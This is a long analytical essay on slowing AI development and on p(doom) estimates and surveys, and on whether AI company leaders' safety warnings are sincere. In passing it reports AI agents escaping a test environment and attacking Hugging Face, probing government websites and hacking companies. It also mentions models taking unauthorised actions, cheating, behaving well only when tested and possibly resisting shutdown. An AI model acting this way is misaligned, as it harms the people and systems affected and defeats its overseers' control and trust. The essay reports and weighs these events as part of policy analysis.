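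| Proposal | What it limits | What triggers the limit | Who decides | How others verify it | Whether it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training beyond GPT-4 for at least six months | Starts at once | Labs, or governments if labs refuse | No method set out | No |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Applies until there is scientific agreement and public support | Not stated | Not stated | No |
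| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | 10^24 FLOP, with monitoring from 10^22 | Council led by the US and China | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews, whistleblowers | Yes, if states sign |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Rate of unchecked progress | Safety falls behind capability | Companies, then governments | Embedded evaluators | Only through later laws or treaties |
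| White House accord, September 2026 | No reported limit on capability | None reported | Company boards | External auditor | No |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Training, internal use and release | Unacceptable risk, or a capability threshold without matching safety | Government agency | Mandatory tests, audits and embedded evaluators | Yes, if Congress passes it |

Only the draft treaty sets a numerical limit on a model's capability, or at least its size, and its drafters say no government is ready to sign it. The proposals that have company support either leave the limit to be set later or don't include one.

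### Whether a halt is infeasible and undesirable

In Part 2, Amodei argues against stopping or pausing AI development. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely.

Most people who want a halt accept Amodei's point about authoritarian states if only one country stops. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Their treaty therefore includes China, and they think even a joint American and Chinese halt would gain only a couple of years unless other countries joined. Amodei's argument is therefore a good reason to oppose a halt by the United States alone, but it mostly doesn't apply to a joint one. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters. He hasn't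 said, although a full pause is the top level of his plan for dealing with China. Presumably he thinks it is infeasible for now rather than impossible.

Trump rejected the slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which described Amodei's essay as an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. But the newspaper objected partly because Amodei combined cooperation with controls on China's supply of chips. China would have less reason to object to a halt that bound both countries equally, though the United States would be harder to persuade because it is ahead and has more to lose.

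The New Indian Express describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses and the country behind races to catch up, and the article argues that Amodei expects this of China. In the model, the country behind stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but cutting its chip supply doesn't stop it. If that is right, showing Chinese officials what happened at Hugging Face could improve safety more than another export control. The model is simple, though, and a lack of chips would still limit how much the country could catch up.

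A halt is also easier to enforce than a speed limit, an advantage Amodei doesn't discuss. Inspectors enforcing a halt need to know whether a large cluster is training a new model, but for a speed limit on self-improvement they also need to know which model is doing the research and how much it contributes. The treaty's ban on research removes some of this advantage, because inspectors can't monitor people's ideas.

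Amodei's second reason, the benefits, is personal as well as economic. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A halt would delay such cures, and its supporters should admit that some patients would die waiting. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent one in five of those deaths, a ten-year halt would result in 120 million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, a halt that lowered the chance of extinction by 1.5 percentage points would save the same number on average. On these invented numbers, people should prefer the halt if they think the risk is substantial and ten years would help reduce it, but not if they think the risk is already tiny. Whether the benefits justify rejecting a halt therefore depends on an estimate of the danger.

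The argument therefore depends mostly on the third reason. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that developers couldn't build AI safely. thezvi's complaint that Amodei never explains his confidence applies to this promise too, since Amodei gives no reason to expect that he would notice if he were wrong. The promise is also weak because, as the race models imply, Anthropic's rivals would continue if it stopped alone, and by Amodei's own account they are only months behind.

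Amodei's best argument for slowing down also supports a halt more strongly than he acknowledges. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. The draft treaty would leave existing systems in use, so researchers could continue to study them. He could respond that developers learn from small failures as models improve, but that again requires each improvement to be small enough that people would survive a failure.

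### Those who oppose any slowdown

Trump has called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express responds by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued in the 1970s that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Stigler's theory explains why a company might ask for rules, but it also gives opponents a reason to distrust those rules.

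According to Freedom Bunker, David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, argues that Amodei should not be running Anthropic if he really believes frontier AI could end humanity. A developer in Tan's model could reply that leaving the race would only change who wins it. That reply is logically sound, but it isn't evidence that a particular company is safer, because every developer can give it, including the most reckless.

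Other opponents warn of a cartel. Zuckerberg told the labs to police themselves without seeking anyone's permission or forming a cartel. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy rules would keep out newcomers who can't afford to comply. It also questions how independent the evaluators are, since METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, though they accept that companies need some way to talk about safety.

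The cartel objection is serious because any effective agreement would reduce competition. In the race model, safety improves when teams compete less fiercely or merge, and competition law exists largely to stop companies from doing either. An agreement is easier to defend if a public agency sets the limit, the terms are open, and companies stay free to compete on price and on everything below the limit. Amodei's proposed law comes closer to this than a private deal under a waiver would.

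China is a harder problem for Amodei. Chinese labs released new flagship models in most months of 2026, and an American law wouldn't bind them. He sometimes puts the American lead at six to 12 months. If each 90-day wait delayed American companies by the full 90 days while Chinese companies kept going, two to four waits would use up that lead. He proposes preserving it with export controls and limits on remote access to data centres, but these also give China less reason to cooperate.

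Il Foglio questions whether the world needs an agreement on the pace of technology to stop an agent from escaping a badly configured test environment. It recommends narrower measures: certified containment, access limited to what agents need, quick incident reporting, and full liability for negligent releases. Governments could require all of these without slowing research or negotiating with Beijing. These measures might well have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but they would be less effective against a model that could find flaws in its containment that the certifying engineers had missed.

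## How likely a catastrophe is said to be

Whether a halt is justified depends partly on how likely disaster is without one. Many people have estimated this probability, which the industry calls p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The best-known estimates lie between 10 and 25 per cent, but they are not all for the same outcome, so they may agree less than the range suggests.

### The numbers

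Amodei has given the most definite figure of any head of a leading AI company. At a conference in Washington on 17 September 2025, he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He gave the other 75 per cent to things going "really, really well", with nothing in between, so he probably didn't mean the numbers very precisely. In 2023 he had given a 10 to 25 per cent chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", a remark that Scher and colleagues quote. Neither phrase mentions extinction, and both would also cover a worldwide dictatorship, even if the AI behind it obeyed the dictator perfectly.

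Musk has given estimates as high as 20 per cent. After releasing Grok 4 in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely be good, and that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called the underlying risk "pretty high" but said he was optimistic. Scher and colleagues also quote Altman, but only his 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity, which gives no number. Both "pretty high" and "greatest threat" could describe a risk of 5 per cent or 50 per cent.

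Some employees have given more exact estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that this was his own view, not the company's, and that he considers the risk from today's models low. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind estimates the chance at 10 per cent or more, which he finds absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

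| Who | When | Probability | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | No date |
| Musk | By 2025 | Up to 20% | "Doom", not defined | No date |
| Hubinger | 2026 | Over 10% | AI killing all humans | Within a decade |
| Hinton | 2026 | 10% | AI killing all humans | Within a decade |
| Bengio | 2023 | 20% | AI turning out "catastrophic" | No date |
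| LeCun | By 2025 | Effectively zero | Existential catastrophe | No date |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 2025 | No figure, but close to certain | Everyone dying | Whenever someone builds superintelligence with present methods |
| Median AI researcher | December 2024 | 10% | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date |
| Median superforecaster | 2022 | 0.38% | AI causing extinction | 2100 |
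| Carlsmith | 2021 | About 5% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 |

Hinton was the most open about how little supports such figures. He told the BBC in September 2026 that 10 per cent did not seem unreasonable, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it", International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says that in the laboratories, 10 per cent can be shorthand for not knowing. People outside them understandably hear it as they would a 10 per cent chance of a plane crashing.

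### Why they are hard to compare

Predictions of catastrophe cover events of very different sizes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts gave 18 out of 24 AI risks a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Its examples of a catastrophic outcome are a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina's losses, about $160 billion in 2021 dollars, would be large enough to count.

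Even careful reporting can confuse the period an estimate covers. Hubinger's decade runs to 2036, but the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the period as "this decade", which has about four years left. A 10 per cent risk over ten years is about 1 per cent a year. If the yearly risk never changed, the total risk by 2100 would be 54 per cent. Someone who gives 10 per cent for the whole period to 2100 is therefore far less worried than Hubinger, though both would answer "10 per cent" in an interview.

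Some estimates also depend on the assumption that somebody builds superintelligence, while others include the chance that nobody does. Someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it is built, and a 20 per cent chance of disaster if it is, has an overall p(doom) of 10 per cent. So does someone who thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that it is built but that disaster is certain if it is. Yudkowsky and Soares make only the conditional claim, so they could consistently give a low overall figure if they expected governments to agree on a ban. Paul Christiano also made a conditional claim when he joined OpenAI's board in September. He expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", and says that most people "could" then die.

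### What the surveys found

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that questions people who have published in leading AI journals or at leading conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers 2,778 of them, surveyed in 2023. The median answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Depending on the question, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, according to DailyAI.

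One result from AI Impacts is a reason to treat these estimates with caution. It asked some respondents how likely it was that people's inability to control AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 10 per cent, twice the median for AI causing the same outcome in any way, although the narrower possibility can't be more likely than the broader one. The two groups of respondents were not identical, so individuals may not have contradicted themselves, but mentioning a specific cause seems to have made disaster easier to imagine.

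AI Impacts collected the answers for its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median for the general question had doubled to 10 per cent. The mean was higher, at 18.3 per cent, because a minority gave very large numbers. Across all three versions of the question, 26 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 25 per cent. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that about one in ten of the people invited replied, and that researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

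The same survey shows how much wording matters when people imagine an unfamiliar future. Respondents expected an even chance by 2042 of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but when asked when machines could do every occupation, they said 2098. The questions sound nearly the same, yet the answers are 56 years apart. I'd therefore trust the survey to show that many AI researchers take the risk seriously, but I wouldn't read much into the difference between 5 and 10 per cent.

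In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament comparing AI experts with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions. The median expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. For AI killing at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12 and about 2 per cent, and months of debate hardly narrowed the gap between the groups.

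The superforecasters' record is a good reason to take them seriously, but it doesn't cover extinction, and it is poor on AI. When the institute asked in 2022 whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the superforecasters put the chance at 2.3 per cent and the experts put it at 8.6 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Bloomberg, drawing on the institute's more recent polling, concluded that AI probably won't kill everyone but that the odds are worryingly high, according to Insider.gr.

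Experts disagree even when asked a precise question. In November 2026 the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg answered 60 to 80 per cent, some respondents called the risk low, and others declined to guess because they thought too little was known, as Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports.

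Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts to find the beliefs behind their differing estimates of the risk. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always switch them off. The other saw it as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself. When asked whether people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, safety researchers averaged 1.29 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, and academics 2.93.

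Field also found that 63 per cent of the experts had, at most, heard of instrumental convergence by name, and that the least worried experts knew the least about such ideas. He suggests explaining the concepts better. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so the others may not be less worried because they know less. Only about ten of the 111 experts were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single fellowship programme.

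*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models answered the AI Impacts question. Their 10% figure matches the latest human median, but this adds little evidence, since models are trained on text in which people discuss these same numbers.

### Carlsmith's calculation

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the risk of catastrophe by breaking the argument for it into six claims about the world by 2070. He gave each claim a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, then multiplied the probabilities.

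| Claim | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands power, and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
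| This grows until practically all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result rises or falls in proportion to each factor. A reader who puts the difficulty of alignment at 80 per cent instead of 40 gets 10.3 per cent, and one who puts it at 10 per cent gets 1.3. The first two factors concern whether anyone will build such systems. A reader who thinks the events of 2026 have settled that can set both to 100 per cent, which raises the result to 9.9 per cent even if their view of the danger itself hasn't changed.

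When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all six factors, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He said that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent, without revising the individual factors.

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) argues in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that nobody has shown that AI can invent new concepts or keep improving itself without people, and he calls predictions that it will soon kill everyone irresponsible. His doubts are a good reason to lower an estimate that relies on an intelligence explosion. They affect Carlsmith's estimate much less, because it doesn't rely on one. It relies on systems outperforming people at some tasks that bring power, and Klainerman himself expects machines to beat people at more and more of the tasks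 traditionally used to measure intelligence.

A different criticism is that multiplying the probabilities of many steps makes the answer too low. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. He gives the example of Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver assumed even odds at each stage and put Trump's chance at about 2 per cent, but Trump won the nomination.

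The bias can arise in several ways. People hesitate to call any step nearly certain, and ten steps at 90 per cent each multiply to only 35 per cent. They also forget to estimate each step as if the earlier ones had already happened. If AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, earlier safeguards must have failed, so later ones are more likely to fail too. Multiplying the steps also leaves out disasters that could happen without one of them.

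Carlsmith accepted the last point and treated his figure as a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI. He answered the others by redoing the calculation with three claims, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He acknowledged that this is only weak reassurance, because he already knew what answer he was used to getting. His better reply is that people who make a single overall guess can overlook how many things have to go wrong. The criticism is a reason to check each factor for false modesty, but it doesn't show that the true figure is high.

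### Amodei and the dice

In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei says he believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". He contrasts this with a picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice", with a fixed chance of disaster. He writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back.

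People can estimate the probability of a risk even when it depends on choices. Several of Carlsmith's factors are partly forecasts of what developers and governments will choose, and Amodei's 25 per cent may include such a forecast too. For example, if good choices meant a 5 per cent risk and bad ones 45 per cent, and each were equally likely, the overall risk would be 25 per cent. Amodei hasn't given such a breakdown or said whether his figure has changed. His "very small" describes the risk only if people choose well, so it can't replace the earlier number.

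The risk also depends on other developers' choices. If five companies could each cause a catastrophe and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of choosing well, the chance that all five would do so is only 59 per cent. Amodei recognises this, which is why he wants laws as well as good practice at Anthropic.

Like Amodei, Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome depends on choice rather than chance, but for them the choice is whether to build superintelligence at all. They expect developers who use anything like present methods to cause the same disaster however careful they are. They disagree with Amodei mainly about how much care can achieve. Hubinger's position is awkward for Amodei, because Hubinger says that researchers have no plan for aligning superintelligence and aren't clearly on track to find one. On his account, the right choices may exist, but nobody yet knows all of them.

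Developers could test part of this by training two versions of each new generation of a model, one with the best available safety methods and one with few. Suppose the version with few seriously misbehaves in 20 per cent of trials every time. If the other version stays at 2 per cent as models become more capable, that would support Amodei's view. If its rate rises from 2 to 5 and then to 12 per cent, the safety methods are becoming less effective, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. Anthropic's experiment on models that learned to cheat gives one such comparison, but showing a trend would take several generations. Developers would also need evidence from ordinary use and from inside the models, since a model that recognises a test may behave well only during tests.

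It would also help if developers gave outside evaluators a forecast, before training a model, of how it will behave in situations that earlier models never faced. Developers who understand what their training does should get better at these forecasts over time. Repeated surprises would suggest that they still don't understand what their training produces.

Neither kind of evidence would settle the matter unless both sides said beforehand what would count against their view. Yudkowsky and Soares can dismiss good results by saying that the models were too weak to gain anything from misbehaving, so they would need to say which results, at what level of capability, would change their minds. Amodei can blame any failure on bad choices, so he would need to say which choices are right before seeing how a model turns out.

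The Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group's median estimate was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. The most useful question they found for narrowing this gap was whether evaluators would conclude before 2030 that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only a small part of the gap.

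## Whether conduct and interests bear the warnings out

Nobody can calculate the probability of a catastrophe, so many people judge the warnings by who gives them. In September 2026 the Associated Press asked what the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI stood to gain by saying that their products could endanger humanity. Critics say the warnings advertise the product, invite rules that favour large companies, and draw attention away from the harm AI does now, though they often do not distinguish between these three claims.

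### The charges

Calling a product too dangerous to release makes it sound very powerful. In Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critic traces such claims back to February 2019, when OpenAI called its early language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full, then released it in stages over the year. Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy team, made the public case for this. In April 2026 Anthropic, which Clark had since co-founded, said much the same about its model Mythos. An AP report carried by ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), adds that the companies were presenting themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed new capital.

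In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser, accused Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Regulatory capture is an industry's control over the rules meant to restrain it. David Strom goes further in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), arguing that the outside evaluators Amodei wants would come from organisations tied to Anthropic by money and personal relationships.

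Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the AP that people were once again discussing existential risk while neglecting military AI, which already helps to kill people. The AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell have also complained that talk of existential risk is a distraction. The editors of *Nature* made a similar complaint in 2023, and so did Nick Clegg when he was Meta's president of global affairs.

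These charges are not entirely consistent. The editors of *Nature* thought that talk of doomsday weakened calls for regulation, while Sacks objects that it strengthens them. Some of the critics also have interests of their own, since Meta builds AI and Sacks invests in technology companies.

### The distraction charge, premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restated the distraction charge as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

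- It increases hype and investment.
- Technology executives dominate debates about policy while asking to regulate themselves.
- Companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians write laws for future AI.

The second premise is that the talk distracts people from present harm if it has these effects. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

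Swoboda and his co-authors find both premises weak. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success caused both the investment and the worry. Executives already had influence, and in industries such as tobacco and energy they have typically used it to play risks down. Companies also respond to present harms that embarrass them. Google, for example, took its Gemini image generator offline in 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. That same year, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

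Swoboda and colleagues reject the second premise, arguing that attention isn't fixed. Interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while people talked more about extinction. But interest might have grown faster without that talk, and they concede that there may be some distraction. One of them also works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Their comparison with tobacco is more persuasive, because companies that want to avoid regulation don't usually announce that their product might kill everyone.

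El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, calls the warnings a speculative ideology that hides how much data and computing power a few companies control. He takes this view from the writers Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff. He separates observable risks, such as job losses, bias and concentrated power, from speculative ones, such as misaligned superintelligence. Confusing the two, he argues, diverts money and policy attention, lets the dominant companies pose as the only credible guardians of safety, and persuades the public to accept present harm as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

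He argues that the danger is speculative, pointing out that no AI system had sustained its own improvement by November 2025. He also compares annual research spending, which rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, which fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit, however fast their abilities are improving. METR found a year later that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which also counts against his argument that returns are diminishing, although people were still directing the research.

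El Louadi makes a stronger case about concentrated power, citing an estimate that four firms control 90 per cent of computing power. But a belief's usefulness to those firms doesn't explain why Hinton or Yudkowsky holds it.

### What each charge predicts

If the warnings are advertising, we would expect companies to emphasise the danger when speaking to customers and investors, and never to let it interfere with sales. If they are a bid for favourable rules, we would expect companies to ask for rules that burden their rivals more than themselves, and perhaps to ask for less regulation in private than in public. If they are a distraction, we would expect companies to say little about the harm AI does now.

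If AI company leaders believe their own warnings, we would expect them to sometimes give up something valuable. They have done so several times, though each act has another possible explanation.

| Act | When | What the company gave up | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back the first Claude for about six months | 2022 | A chance to launch before ChatGPT | None obvious, but the account is Amodei's own |
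| Anthropic withholds Mythos | February to June 2026 | Part of its lead over rivals | Liability if criminals used the model |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | August 2026 | Two weeks of that work | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| Anthropic pauses training of unreleased models | Summer 2026 | Several weeks of that work | Its models had taken unauthorised actions in tests |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models | September 2026 | Progress on those models | Its agents had probed US government websites |
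| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Sales of a new flagship | Customers might sue over unauthorised actions |
| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model | November 2026 to January 2027 | At least six weeks | Protecting the model from theft |

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the 2022 delay had "real commercial consequences". Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic's summer pause followed two incidents, including one in a British government cybersecurity test.

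Pauses after an incident are weak evidence that a company fears superintelligence, because a company without that fear would also stop to investigate a serious safety failure. The pauses do show that safety problems can interrupt training, which the charge that the warnings are advertising gives no reason to expect.

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because the company had planned to release the model within weeks. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised the safety concerns. A company using danger as a selling point might instead have launched the model to selected customers with a warning. OpenAI's loss was limited, though, because it already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and GPT-6.2 Astra followed later in the autumn.

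Anthropic's delay is the most interesting of these acts because Amodei says no particular incident prompted it. If the company's lead is three months, a six-week delay is nearly half of it. Meanwhile, its rival Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

### The dropped pledge

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge was part of its responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter precautions for more capable models. Amodei had cited the policy and the delay of Claude to the Council on Foreign Relations as examples of the company's caution. Futurism reports that Anthropic gave several reasons for dropping the pledge, including an "anti-regulatory political climate".

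Anthropic's reasoning is defensible if a company that pauses alone only hands its lead to someone less careful. But that was also true when Anthropic made the pledge, and a promise to stop is useful mainly when stopping would hurt the company. Nine months later Anthropic delayed a model anyway, though its new policy did not formally require it to. Still, the change in policy gives outsiders less reason to rely on the company's other promises, including Amodei's promise to stop if safe AI proves impossible.

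Anthropic also kept releasing models. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading. Amodei had said that pacing didn't mean halting progress, so these releases don't break his word. In November he held some newer models back from general release until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse.

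### The stock listing

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Clark's essay on AI that builds itself appeared three days later. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October and listed on 19 November, raising a record $81 billion. Amodei published his second pacing essay on 30 November, and the shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

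A critic writing on Tech Trenches thinks this calendar needs no explanation, but admits that nobody can prove anyone timed the warnings. The rise in the shares is hard to interpret because MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic that day, so index funds had to buy. Coincidences are also likely at a busy company. If a company has a launch or financing event every 30 days, an essay published on a random day has a 70 per cent chance of falling within ten days of one. Anthropic had four such events between 22 September and 19 November.

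The critic's other points are better. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay as a business risk in its prospectus, so the essay presented an old decision as a new example of leadership. The stated reasons also differed. Anthropic said in the prospectus that it had delayed training for more than a month to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, from theft, but by 30 November Amodei was citing alignment as well. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) notes that protecting the weights also protects the company's intellectual property.

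Outsiders also cannot verify the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date and Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough to begin. The critic still believes that the company delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The disclosure is therefore better evidence than the essay. Anthropic could easily settle the matter by letting its embedded evaluators confirm both dates and publish a log of how it uses new models during its 14-day waiting period.

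### What Anthropic told investors and Congress

Anthropic's prospectus told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist shutdown, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Investors are the people a company most wants to impress, so the filing also bears on the charge that such warnings are advertising. It is weak evidence, though, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

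*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, finds that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and how much it would pay for safety. If Anthropic were using fear as a sales pitch, it should have done so in this filing. The finding still reflects badly on the company, because it gave investors a milder warning than Amodei gives the public. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved the self-improvement that Amodei wants Congress to slow down. He objects only to full self-improvement, but the plan gives the company a strong reason to get close to it.

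Anthropic's lobbying gives more support to the charge about rules. Tech Trenches describes a 37-page draft bill, reported by Politico on 16 October, that the company had been promoting in Congress. The bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Within days, an Anthropic policy official said the company would change the language on state law. Six weeks after Politico's report, Amodei publicly called for a regulator that could block training runs, and for states to be free to go further.

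He may have changed his mind, or the draft may have been what Anthropic thought Congress would pass. But a company seeking comfortable rules would ask for less in private. The law Amodei proposes would also burden smaller companies near the frontier more than Anthropic, as its opponents complain. But it would bind Anthropic too, and a company mainly interested in hurting rivals wouldn't choose to slow its own main business plan. A simpler remedy for Strom's worry about friendly evaluators is for the government to choose them and exclude anyone with financial ties to the companies.

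The distraction charge fits Anthropic's conduct least well. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, as Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) records. The company also refused to let the military use its current models in autonomous weapons, one of the present dangers that Shoker wants people to discuss. Google has a worse record on present dangers. It did not disclose that Gemini had hacked into three companies until *The Wall Street Journal* asked, four months after the event.

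### What the charges can't explain

People with no AI product to sell give the same warnings. Hinton left Google to speak freely, and Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban that would stop the companies from building superintelligence. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned in September 2026 and called for a pause. Researchers and campaigners also have interests, since warning about AI can bring them attention and grants, but they have no reason to help Anthropic sell shares.

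Some leaders also gave the warning before they had anything to sell. Altman and Musk did so before OpenAI existed, and Amodei worked on AI risks in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. Altman then said less about extinction as ChatGPT grew, the opposite of what one would expect if the warnings were advertising. This history makes it unlikely that these leaders invented the worry as a marketing device, but it doesn't guarantee that they are sincere now, particularly when billions of dollars depend on what they say.

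Albergotti, who has covered technology companies for years, concluded in 2025 that Amodei and Clark "aren't faking it". That is one reporter's impression, but most of the conduct described here is consistent with it.

### Critics who want the leaders to do more

Other critics accept that the leaders are worried but complain that they don't act like it. The AI safety commentator Liron Shapira thinks Anthropic's staff are sincere, and that this makes matters worse. He argues that if the people most concerned about safety are building the technology, everyone else can feel comfortable building it too. thezvi calls even the standard that Anthropic wants other companies to match "woefully inadequate".

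Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* points out that Amodei, in his January essay, expected powerful AI within one or two years but wanted strict laws to wait for stronger evidence. California took almost three years after ChatGPT's launch to pass a fairly light transparency law. At that speed, binding rules would arrive after the systems they were meant to control. This criticism was fair in January. Amodei's November proposals answer much of it, though Congress has yet to pass any of them.

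Some of the critics feel misled. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early staff and investors the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models and wouldn't push the frontier. Anthropic later released models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging that its policy had changed. If the account is accurate, competition changed what Anthropic was willing to do long before it dropped the pledge to pause.

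### Sincerity and truth

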